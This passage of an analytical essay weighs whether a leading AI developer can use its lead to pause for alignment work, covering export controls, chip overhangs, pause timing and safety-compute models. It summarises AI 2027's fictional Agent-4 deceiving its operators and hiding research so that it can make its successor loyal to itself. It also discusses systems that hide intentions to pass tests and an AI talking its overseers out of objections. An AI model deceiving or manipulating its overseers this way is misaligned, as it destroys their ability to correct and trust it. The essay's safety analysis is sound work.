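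The 80 per cent result depends on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so it is not an estimate of the probability that early leads last. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs started with a positive λ, which is enough in this model to make the blocs diverge. The top of the range also depends on a judgement about whether leads last. To get 0.50, Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates its AI research, that this makes its software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after rivals imitate it. If the follower automates three months later, as in the example above, much less of the speed-up might survive.

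A bigger limitation for anyone hoping to use a lead to slow down is that the model leaves out alignment failures and loss of control, so its leader has no reason to slow down and never does. A positive λ means that the leader's AI is building better AI, which is what makes the lead last. A leader that halts capability work stops that process. The simulations therefore show how a lead might survive while the leader keeps advancing, but the plan needs the lead to survive a halt in capability work.

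Sytsma also tested whether the follower could hold the leader back once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package of measures, which limited both the leader's technology and its hardware growth, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of runs without self-reinforcing AI progress but in only 12 per cent of runs with it. Acting earlier worked better, but still succeeded only about a quarter of the time when progress was self-reinforcing. A follower that believed these results would want to act before the lead grew.

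### Export controls, security and secrecy

A lead may not last on its own, so people who favour the plan usually want to slow the rival down. Anthropic made the fullest recent case for this in May 2026. It argued that if the United States and its allies acted at once, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and make distillation harder and clearly illegal. Anthropic also wanted the government to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese systems would not become the world's cheap standard.

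In the scenario where this succeeds, models that American companies release in 2028 have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for advanced AI. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic argued that such a close race would also harm safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

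Export controls are especially useful to a leader that intends to slow down, because they limit how fast the rival can move during the pause. In the earlier example of a six-month gap, cutting the rival's speed from two thirds of the leader's to one third doubles the catch-up time to 18 months. Controls on distillation and chips also support each other, since a company needs a fair amount of computing power to train a model on what it has copied.

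Many people worry that controls push China to build its own chip industry and find more efficient methods. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, answered that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still can't make advanced ones in large numbers. It also argued that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need chips. Executives at leading Chinese companies have named the chip shortage as a main obstacle, which is good evidence that the controls hurt. It is much less certain that the controls could produce a lead of one or two years. After several years of controls, China was still only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes, and it may be right, but its explanation is untested because nobody has yet closed them.

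*2028* argues for a longer lead but doesn't propose that anyone use it to slow down. In its good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and American companies are still releasing much more capable models. Amodei had suggested in 2025 that democracies might use part of such a lead to work on interpretability, but the paper leaves this out.

Secrecy and better security protect against theft and copying, and they matter more as the leader's best models stay inside the company. But they may not hold a rival back for long. Restricting Mythos Preview, for example, did not stop Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3 five months later. During a slowdown, secrecy also prevents a rival from knowing whether the leader has paused or is secretly racing ahead, and the rival may well assume the leader is racing.

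That is part of a wider objection that trying to hold a lead provokes the rival. Martindale reported that China warned in September 2026 of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a common technique throughout the industry.

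*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the strongest version of this objection, arguing that anyone who accepts the reasons for racing to superintelligence should prefer to cooperate. A state races because it expects that getting there first will give it a decisive military advantage. A rival that expects the same has a strong reason to stop it, which makes war between great powers more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, and that is when the winner is most likely to lose control of its system.

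Anthropic expects a large lead to help cooperation by giving China more reason to negotiate about safety. It also considers China strongly motivated to lead in AI whatever the United States does. China's early spending on chips supports that view, and the public evidence that the United States has provoked China consists mostly of angry statements. But the dangerous reaction would come later, when the lead looked close to decisive, and China's behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of how it would react then. Carlsmith adds that a country that treats its rival as certain to race gives the rival a reason to race.

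The objection doesn't rule out chip controls, but it means a leader hoping to slow down safely has to slow its rival without convincing the rival that defeat is near, and nobody has shown how to do both.

### The "dry tinder" problem

Even if a pause holds, chips and knowledge may pile up during it, so that AI development goes much faster when it resumes. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways that restraint can backfire. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, applies this argument in detail to Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. It compares the situation to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire.

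Under Plan A, developers stop improving their software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. The world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

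Know-how would also accumulate, because Plan A lets companies research new algorithms if they publish them. An international body then decides which ones are too dangerous to use, but a country that broke the deal could use all the banned methods at once. Over time, more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this. Each might be tempted to move first, since the winner could have superintelligence within a week.

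The AI Futures Project anticipated this and proposes giving each side the means to destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that this would work. If one side broke the deal, the other would have to detect the violation and respond almost at once, because even a few days' delay could be too long. It might also not want to respond. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would give up much of its economy and might still lose the race, because the Americans could already have copied their new models elsewhere. One of Forethought's suggestions is to let highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without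 human approval.

There is still a good argument for letting chips accumulate. With more computing power, developers can get better results from models that reason in readable text, which people can check. Getting the same results from cleverer software may mean using models that think in internal numbers no human can read. Forethought accepts that this is a large advantage, but it leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly, partly because that makes it easier to change course. People can build more chips later, but they will be reluctant to tear down data centres they already have. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

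How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a pause. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. If there would have been no explosion because developers had too few chips, a pause that leaves them with enough could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

The problem is much smaller for a leader that uses a few months of its lead to pause. In the first years of Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a six-month pause would roughly double the stock of chips and make an intelligence explosion about 1.8 times faster, taking just under seven months instead of a year. After a one-year pause, it would take just under four months. The leader can at least use its own extra chips for safety work while it waits. But a rival that reaches the dangerous level after the pause will have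 had longer to collect chips, and it may have learned nothing from the leader's safety research.

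## When to slow down

A leader can use each month of its lead only once. If it stops for three months this year while its rival keeps working, it won't have those months to use later, when its systems are far more capable. It therefore has to judge when slowing down will help most before it has seen those later systems.

### Why waiting has a cost

A developer that stops building more capable AI still faces some danger from running the systems that already exist. State hazard is the risk per unit of time from operating AI at its present level, and it continues during a pause. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable system. Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), as Damon Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state hazard, because that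 risk adds up for as long as humanity stays exposed. Creating the first superintelligence is a step, and its risk comes in a single burst.

Gan puts both hazards into one formula:

**monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)**

S is the developer's stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.7 to it halves the hazard. During a pause the speed is zero, so step hazard disappears but state hazard remains. A developer that only slows down still takes all the same steps and spends longer at each dangerous level, so its overall risk rises if its safety research achieves nothing. In that case, cutting capability research from half of a company's computing power to about 8 per cent would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's main scenario.

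So a pause has to pay for itself in knowledge:

**value of a month's pause = (fraction of later hazard that a month's research removes × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still**

At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed run carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. At the start, standing still for a month of research removes about 8 per cent of the later hazard, or 0.12, and adds only 0.002. By month 16, standing still adds more hazard than the research removes, because the current model is very dangerous to keep running and little hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

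That last result depends on the assumption that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late is worth more than these figures indicate.

Gan finds that a 12-month stop at the very start would lower the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything during it, because the developer's stock of chips would keep growing and it would pass through the dangerous levels faster after resuming. This is the opposite of the "dry tinder" worry. The finding holds only if a step doesn't become riskier when steps come in quick succession, which people with that worry doubt.

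### Scale first, prepare meanwhile

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Josh Clymer advises an imaginary company, Magma, to slow down fairly late. He thinks Magma should scale up at close to full speed until AI makes its software research about three times as fast, though he admits that the number three is fairly arbitrary. He assumes that Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year.

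Before that point, safety work shouldn't slow Magma by more than about 5 per cent, and most of it should prepare for later systems instead of reducing the risks of current ones. Clymer gives priority to work that has to start early. Magma should warn people about the dangers, learn how to get trustworthy safety research out of AI systems, and begin security measures with long lead times, such as protections built into chips.

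He weighs the benefits of scaling against its risks, and both change over time. Early on, scaling brings better AI researchers, more computing power, more influence and more convincing demonstrations of risk. It does little harm, because the systems are too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe and rivals wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Later, the systems themselves become dangerous. Making them more capable also helps less, because Magma's safety methods limit how much reliable safety work it can get from a model, and a slightly smarter model doesn't make a warning much more persuasive.

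Clymer is fairly confident that Magma should slow down at some point after the threshold, but he finds it hard to say when, so his advice helps a leader prepare for a slowdown but not decide when to begin. He says Magma should always take a coordinated pause if one looks possible. Otherwise, he suggests with less confidence that Magma should go on to automate its research fully if it is keeping up with the leaders. If rivals are about to leave it decisively behind, he suggests it drop out and put its resources into safety while it still has some influence.

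### Are late months worth more?

The usual reason for waiting to slow down is that AI will make safety research faster. Clymer gives the example of AI assistance that speeds up progress tenfold for eight months. Researchers would then get through what would take 80 months at today's pace, or nearly seven years (he rounds it to six).

The tenfold figure is doubtful because alignment research may not speed up as much as capability research. AI systems learn best when results can be checked quickly, such as whether code runs, and much alignment research consists of arguments that are hard to check. The alignment roadmap supplementing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes an estimate that the safety speed-up equals the capability speed-up to the power of 0.6. By that rule, when capability research speeds up tenfold, safety research speeds up fourfold, and the eight months equal 32 months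 of safety research instead of 80. The group expects safety research to fall further behind once AI is superhuman at coding.

A fourfold speedup in safety research is still a strong reason to slow down late rather than early. But safety work falls behind if capability research speeds up even more. Suppose each month of capability progress needs a month of safety research to match it, with both measured at the old pace. If a developer runs capability research at ten times that pace and safety research at four times for six months, it ends up 36 months of safety work short. Making that up at the fourfold rate would take a nine-month pause in capability research, which is longer than most leaders could take without losing their lead. A leader can therefore wait until the fast period begins, but has to slow down soon after.

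Gan tested the timing of a 12-month pause and found that pausing later helped less. Knowledge gained early makes every later step safer, while a late pause comes after some of the danger has passed. A later start could be better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early knowledge loses its value for later models.

| Safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
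|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen, and even then it helps by 3 points. These results suggest that once AI research is largely automated, a leader gains little by waiting for a better moment to slow down. They don't support pausing today, because month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, which is probably well past Clymer's threshold.

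### The AI Futures Project's roadmap

The roadmap for Plan C, the case without an international deal, is more definite about when to stop. The AI Futures Project assumes a responsible company whose leadership would accept a slowdown of several months but still leans towards going ahead. It also assumes that another company, American or foreign, would overtake this one within 1 to 12 months. The group presents the roadmap as rough working notes and acknowledges that a lead that short doesn't provide much assurance, and that arguably the most likely result of following the plan is that misaligned AI takes over anyway.

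The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation** has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** follows. The company's systems are now capable enough that hidden hostile aims would be a serious danger, and useful enough to do much of the safety research. The company keeps scaling while it guards against the danger and tries to get good safety work out of them.
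3. **The pause** uses up most of the lead.
4. **After handoff**, AI systems run further development, its safety work and the strategy.

By default, the pause begins when the company's systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if the company can make them trustworthy. The company uses the pause to try to make them trustworthy. Pausing at this point gives it the most capable helpers it can use and lets it study systems close to the ones it will eventually rely on.

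Making the AI more capable before handoff would help little. People still have to understand its safety research well enough to check it, so a smarter system would sit idle much of the time while they did, and it would also be more dangerous. The plan assumes that the risk before the stopping point is fairly low compared with the risk beyond it.

The speed-up in AI research at the stopping point is uncertain, with a tentative 80 per cent range of 5 to 100 times. If the 0.6 rule held over that whole range, safety research would move 2.6 to 16 times as fast as it does today, and a five-month pause would be worth 13 to 79 months of work at today's pace.

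The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause. After handoff, the AI systems will need time to keep their successors aligned while rivals close in. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively gives the systems a better than 90 per cent chance of managing this with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, if the handoff goes well. If a month is enough, a company six months ahead could pause for about five. A company one month ahead, at the bottom of the roadmap's range, would have to choose between pausing and keeping that month in reserve.

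Each extra week of pause makes the systems more trustworthy at handoff but leaves them less time afterwards. Greenblatt expects that the company will have to guess the best split between time before and after handoff when it gets there. In the roadmap, signs of scheming are a reason to pause longer, and fast-moving competitors are a reason to pause for less time.

Greenblatt also advises handing off to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. AI about as capable as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as they do, so progress would be quick enough. More capable systems would probably be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

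### Three ways to slow down

A leading company can stop completely at a threshold, slow down early and approach the threshold gradually, or move at its rival's pace. The first two can use up the same amount of lead but leave the company in very different positions.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival moving at full speed, and a year of full-speed work away from the stopping point. If it goes at full speed and then stops, it has six months with systems at that level before the rival arrives. If it goes at two thirds of full speed, the year's work takes 18 months, and it reaches the stopping point at the same time as its rival. Both choices provide six extra months for safety research. If AI's help with that research grows steadily from twofold to fourfold over the period, six months spread along the way are worth about 18 months of today's work, and six months at the end are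 worth 24. The advantage of saving the time for the end is much smaller here than in the tenfold example, but the gradual approach also leaves the company with no lead at the most dangerous point.

A full stop is therefore best when the lead is short, the company can keep its systems under control up to the threshold, and those systems make safety research much faster. These are the roadmap's default conditions.

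Slowing early is better when the company doubts that it can control its systems all the way to the threshold. It also makes sense with a long lead, because the company can slow down on the way and still have enough time left for a stop. Slowing early is also more useful if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, as in Gan's first two cases.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a more general argument for caution during development. People learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, and holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the news is bad. The paper favours a speed limit that changes as evidence comes in, and proves that such a limit is robust to how a company learns and what it wants. However, the argument is about regulation, and a company that adopts a speed limit alone gives up some of its lead.

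A leader can slow to its rival's pace and lose almost none of its lead, but only in unusual conditions. The AI Futures Project considers a case where American companies are well coordinated, their security is poor, and most of China's progress comes from leaked American models and methods. Slowing America then also slows China. Suppose China's own work gives it a fifth of America's full speed, and leaks add 60 per cent of whatever speed America is moving at. With America at full speed, China moves at 80 per cent. If America drops to half speed, China also falls to half speed, and the gap stops changing. America could then take twice as long over every remaining step without losing any of its lead, and still use that lead to stop completely at the threshold.

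This doesn't work for a company whose nearest rival does its own frontier research, because that rival would keep going. Even a country would have to know how fast its rival is really moving, including on any secret projects. If the leader's security were good, the rival would depend less on leaks, so it would slow down less when the leader did.

### Bostrom on early and late pauses

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also prefers late pauses, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He distinguishes the time before AGI is technically ready from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. Once AGI exists, safety researchers can study the real system instead of only its weaker predecessors, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with weeks or months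 of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and finally very slow progress.

The best pause in his model therefore starts as soon as the system is ready and often lasts a few months to a few years. In some versions, it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner. But he assumes there will be a windfall. His argument for it is plausible, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

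Most of his case for hurrying comes from a different cost of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now. He supposes that superintelligence could extend their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. On that basis, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded 97 per cent. If waiting makes it safer, his simplest model gives this rule:

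**launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is today's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07 per cent), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, r is about 0.69. People should then wait about 2.6 years and launch at a risk of 3.4 per cent.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent at present. Binder had already found it worrying in 2021 that people who care about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity as a whole. Bostrom notes in the forum version of his paper that he left out which timing would most reduce the risk to humanity's whole future. Giving weight to future generations makes long delays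 easier to justify and weakens the reason to hurry towards AGI, but it doesn't affect the case for pausing once AGI exists, which rests on the windfall.

Bostrom compares kinds of pause and finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use its lead to slow down, partly because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up and so is unlikely to become a permanent ban. He also argues against pausing too early, because people who see no benefit from the first pause may refuse another one when it would be useful.

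### Missing the moment

A company that plans to stop at a threshold may not notice when it gets there. The AI Futures Project predicts that real companies will miss the threshold, scale too far, try to keep people in charge for too long, and hand over control by default because people can no longer follow what is happening. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes an imaginary committee that still has formal authority over an AI system. The system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object because the AI has talked it out of every previous objection.

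Speed makes this worse. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half of the capability gain and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months, so a company that reviewed its position every quarter could miss most of the danger.

The group proposes measuring the thresholds carefully and handing over control deliberately. Bostrom similarly recommends that the company launch sooner after good safety test results and keep working after bad ones. The tests in his model are crude. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so testing exposes a very dangerous system but rarely distinguishes a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system that hid its intentions could pass even more often.

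With tests this weak, stopping a little early is safer. In the case most favourable to waiting, Gan finds that starting the 12-month pause nine months too soon leaves the risk 3 points higher than starting on time would. In his main scenario, a pause that begins in the final two months can add to the risk. A company unsure whether it has reached the threshold should probably act as though it has, at least once AI is doing most of its research.

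A more basic objection is that racing to the threshold is already too dangerous. Clymer replies that systems below his threefold mark probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe, and that the main new risk from systems just above it is that they help other developers catch up. The AI Futures Project accepts some risk of losing control on the way in exchange for more time to make the handoff safe. In Gan's scenario, the monthly chance of catastrophe is under half a per cent when AI first automates software engineering, but reaches 70 per cent by the end. Those numbers come from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, though, so they don't independently support its plan.

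If the early systems are more dangerous than these writers think, the leader should stop sooner, even if that means less help from AI and a worse chance of finishing the safety work before its lead runs out. It could also drop out of the race. The writers find it quite plausible that dropping out will seem the obviously right choice in hindsight, but they doubt that any chief executive would allow it.

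## How much time is enough

A leader that slows down at the right moment can still run out of time. The plan's fourth premise is that the months gained lower the risk enough to justify the delay. Estimates of how long the alignment work takes range from a few months to several decades.

### Risk against time

This plan depends on how far safety work can reduce the chance of catastrophe within the length of a lead. The table shows three curves for how that chance falls with months of safety work, all starting at 75 per cent. The steady one follows from Gan's model, for an early pause in which the leader moves its computing power from capability research to safety. The other two are invented for comparison.

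| Months spent | Early gains | Steady gains | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 55% | 74% |
| 6 | 30% | 37% | 72% |
| 12 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| 24 | 22% | 3% | 20% |

If gains come early, a company with a six-month lead should use it for alignment work. The first three months provide 35 of the 45 points of risk reduction, so the company could then resume capability work and keep the other three months in reserve. If gains start slowly, using up the entire six-month lead lowers the risk by only 3 points. Two years would lower it by 55 points, but no company or country has a two-year lead. Anyone who expects a slow start should work toward an international agreement instead.

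The curve can also express uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Suppose someone thinks the work could take anywhere from one month to 1,000 months, and considers each doubling of the time equally likely to be the one that finishes it. The first six months then bring a 26 per cent chance of success, the next six add 10 percentage points, and the twelve after that add another 10. So a person who thinks the problem may well take decades can still favour a short pause. The whole benefit comes from the chance that the problem is moderately hard, meaning that developers would fail at full speed but succeed with a few extra months. Someone who is sure the work takes decades sees no such chance, so their curve starts slowly.

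### Cutting the danger 57-fold

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how much safety research a leader would need if the law limited how dangerous its systems could be. The AI Futures Project has proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government cap it at, for example, 1 per cent a month. Gan uses a cap of about 5 per cent a month for three leading companies together, or roughly 1.6 per cent each.

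In his model, safety knowledge scales down the hazard of every later system by the same proportion. Without any such knowledge, just running the AI that exists at the end of the 18-month scenario would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe about 94 per cent likely within a month. The cap is 0.049. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard about 57-fold. Five halvings divide it by 32 and six divide it by 64, so the leader needs about 5.8 halvings:

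**months of safety research needed = 5.8 × months per halving**

The work takes about six months if each halving takes one month, and about seventeen months if each takes about three. Gan's figure is 2.9 months per halving when the leader uses all of its computing power for safety.

Suppose the leader has a year before its rival catches up, and does all the work during a complete stop. A year is enough only if each halving of the hazard takes about two months or less. At one month per halving, the leader finishes with six months to spare. At three months, it manages only four halvings, which leaves the hazard at about three and a half times the cap.

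Gan's own comparison is more generous because safety research can also continue while the leader develops its next systems. The 18 months of development plus the year of delay give the leader 30 months, so 17 months fits easily. The task would still be possible if each halving took up to about five months. But that limit assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for all 30 months, which leaves none for building the systems.

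Gan also describes a schedule that a leader could actually follow. The leader stops development for a year and puts everything into safety. It then follows its original development path, which by then takes only an eighth of its computing power, and spends the rest on safety. This schedule meets the cap if a halving takes no more than a little over four months. At that limit, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, however, and a company could hardly survive that without government support.

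If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a less demanding schedule is enough. The leader stops for seven and a half months, then gives customers 39 per cent of its computing power. Customers lose about half the services they would have had over two years, and the risk is again 8 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. A company that just slows down whenever it reaches the cap uses 12 months of lead in the main scenario, 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Even at the main scenario's productivity, the year-long stop fails if half of what researchers learn from early systems no longer applies to the final ones.

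Nobody has measured this productivity, which determines whether a year is enough. Gan derived it from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which thought that its system of assessors and caps would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. Gan treated that system as a one-year pause with 5 per cent of computing power on safety, and calculated that research would have to remove 8 per cent of later hazard per month to produce the same drop, halving the hazard every eight months. Putting all the computing power into safety gives safety research 20 times as much but speeds up learning less than threefold, which gives the halving time of 2.9 months.

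The 57 is also a pessimist's number. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent instead of 75, the hazard would be about 13 times smaller at every stage. Under the same cap, the leader would need only a fourfold cut, which is about two halvings or six months at Gan's rate. (Gan lowers the cap along with the risk, so his own results don't change.)

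Meeting the cap doesn't make the leader safe. Companies that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's schedules are much safer because their hazard stays far below the cap for most of that time.

### How much computing power safety should get

A leader can also do more safety work each month by giving that work more computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a company that uses half its computing power for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety. The 5 per cent is assumed but realistic, since Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

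If the company may take up to about two months' worth of services from its customers over the 18 months, it can raise safety's share of computing power to 14.8 per cent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. The risk drops to 51 per cent if the company concentrates the same loss of services at the start, giving safety more than a third of the computing power at first and bringing its share back to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. This works better because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later step, and because early computing power is worth less to customers while the models are weaker.

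Neither change delays any AI model, so the company gets a 24-point reduction without using any of its lead. By the same calculation, a leader that pauses for six months while safety still has only 5 per cent of its computing power gets a reduction of about 18 points. A careful company should probably raise safety's share well before it considers pausing.

The 14.8 per cent share depends on how much service the company lets its customers lose, so it isn't an ideal share. If customers give up about 70 per cent of their services over the period, the risk falls to 30 per cent with no delay. If the company can also cut capability research, the risk falls to 21 per cent and the company uses less than three months of its lead. In this model, halving the share for capability research delays the end of the 18 months by only about four months, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

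Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers usually sacrifices less, but the reverse is true once capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research may have been below the threshold, but it suggests that Anthropic could free computing power for more safety work by slowing its own capability research.

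These results depend on an assumption about diminishing returns. In the model, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only a fifth, because half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power. A larger share would do more good than Gan's figures suggest if alignment research relies more heavily on computing power, and less if the main shortage is ideas.

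### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

The most detailed story of a company using its lead for alignment work is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its best system, Agent-4, makes AI research about fifty times faster and shows signs of deceiving the people who run it. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

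OpenBrain spends October finding out what is wrong. It stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Isolated copies give contradictory answers when questioned about their earlier work. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the researchers discover that it had largely worked out how to interpret the inside of AI models and was hiding the method so that it could make its successor loyal to itself.

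By November the company has trained a replacement, Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research only twentyfold and still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. Hundreds of researchers then use it to test training methods, reading its reasoning each time to see which goals it has picked up. In January 2028 this work produces Safer-2, which is aligned. By April the company has an AI far beyond the best humans in every field.

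The two-month lead doesn't cover all this, and by December the two companies have equally capable systems. OpenBrain gets ahead again because the president has closed five other American AI projects and sold it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by 25 per cent at first and later by 40 per cent. A company that couldn't count on extra computing power or cyberattacks against its rival would have had to finish in two months or fall behind.

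The assumed pace of the alignment work is also optimistic. At twenty times today's speed, two months with Safer-1 would equal more than three years of research at today's pace. But by the rule of thumb in the group's later roadmap, safety research would speed up only about sixfold, so the two months would equal about a year.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 isn't based on an estimate of how long alignment takes. The AI Futures Project first wrote the ending it found most plausible, in which OpenBrain races on and its AI kills everyone. It then went back to the committee's vote and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control. AI 2027 says that this second ending isn't a recommendation, makes optimistic technical assumptions, and needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It also says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all. Even in this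 ending, DeepCent builds a misaligned superintelligence of its own, and in the project's summary the United States has to give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a long halt to AI development, admired the AI 2027 forecast but thought only its race ending was realistic. The slowdown ending, the reviewer wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The slowdown ending is best read as a list of things that would have to go right. It can't show that a few months are enough, because its writers chose the outcome before they wrote the steps.

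### Months, years or decades

People who think a short pause could be enough expect AI to do most of the alignment work. Karnofsky's several-month lead and Clymer's eight months of tenfold faster research both depend on this. Amodei hopes for somewhat longer. According to Gan, Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down could gain a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That is his estimate of the time a slowdown could provide, and he may think the work requires more.

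Others inside the companies give no figure but doubt that the present pace can continue. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

Geoffrey Irving wants AI development to slow down now, and would have preferred it to slow down earlier. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and before that worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he expected superintelligence within two to three years. He thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He would welcome a pause of at least a few months just before a dangerous training run, partly because it would let developers use safer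 methods that are two to ten times slower. He would also like governments to try for a longer, coordinated slowdown, and he hopes superintelligence takes another 10 to 20 years.

Irving's main reason is that all the evidence about alignment comes from models whose mistakes people can still recognise and correct. Beyond human level, models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors, and methods that worked before may stop working. Irving gives a small example from DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. If alignment similarly fails to carry over to stronger systems, months of good results on weaker ones lower the risk by less than they seem to.

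Plan A's delay to 2040 is also far longer than any company's lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can hold it back until the world is ready. MIRI would go further, and has drafted an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. Its supporters still want superintelligence eventually, but many want to make human researchers more intelligent first.

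Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a MIRI-style halt disagree mainly about whether AI can do the hard parts of alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. If it can, a developer should build the most capable AI it can keep under control and use it for that research. If it can't, AI assistance adds little and the work goes at human speed. Plan A's supporters also worry that no agreement would last 30 years. Some of them have run wargames in which such agreements often broke down.

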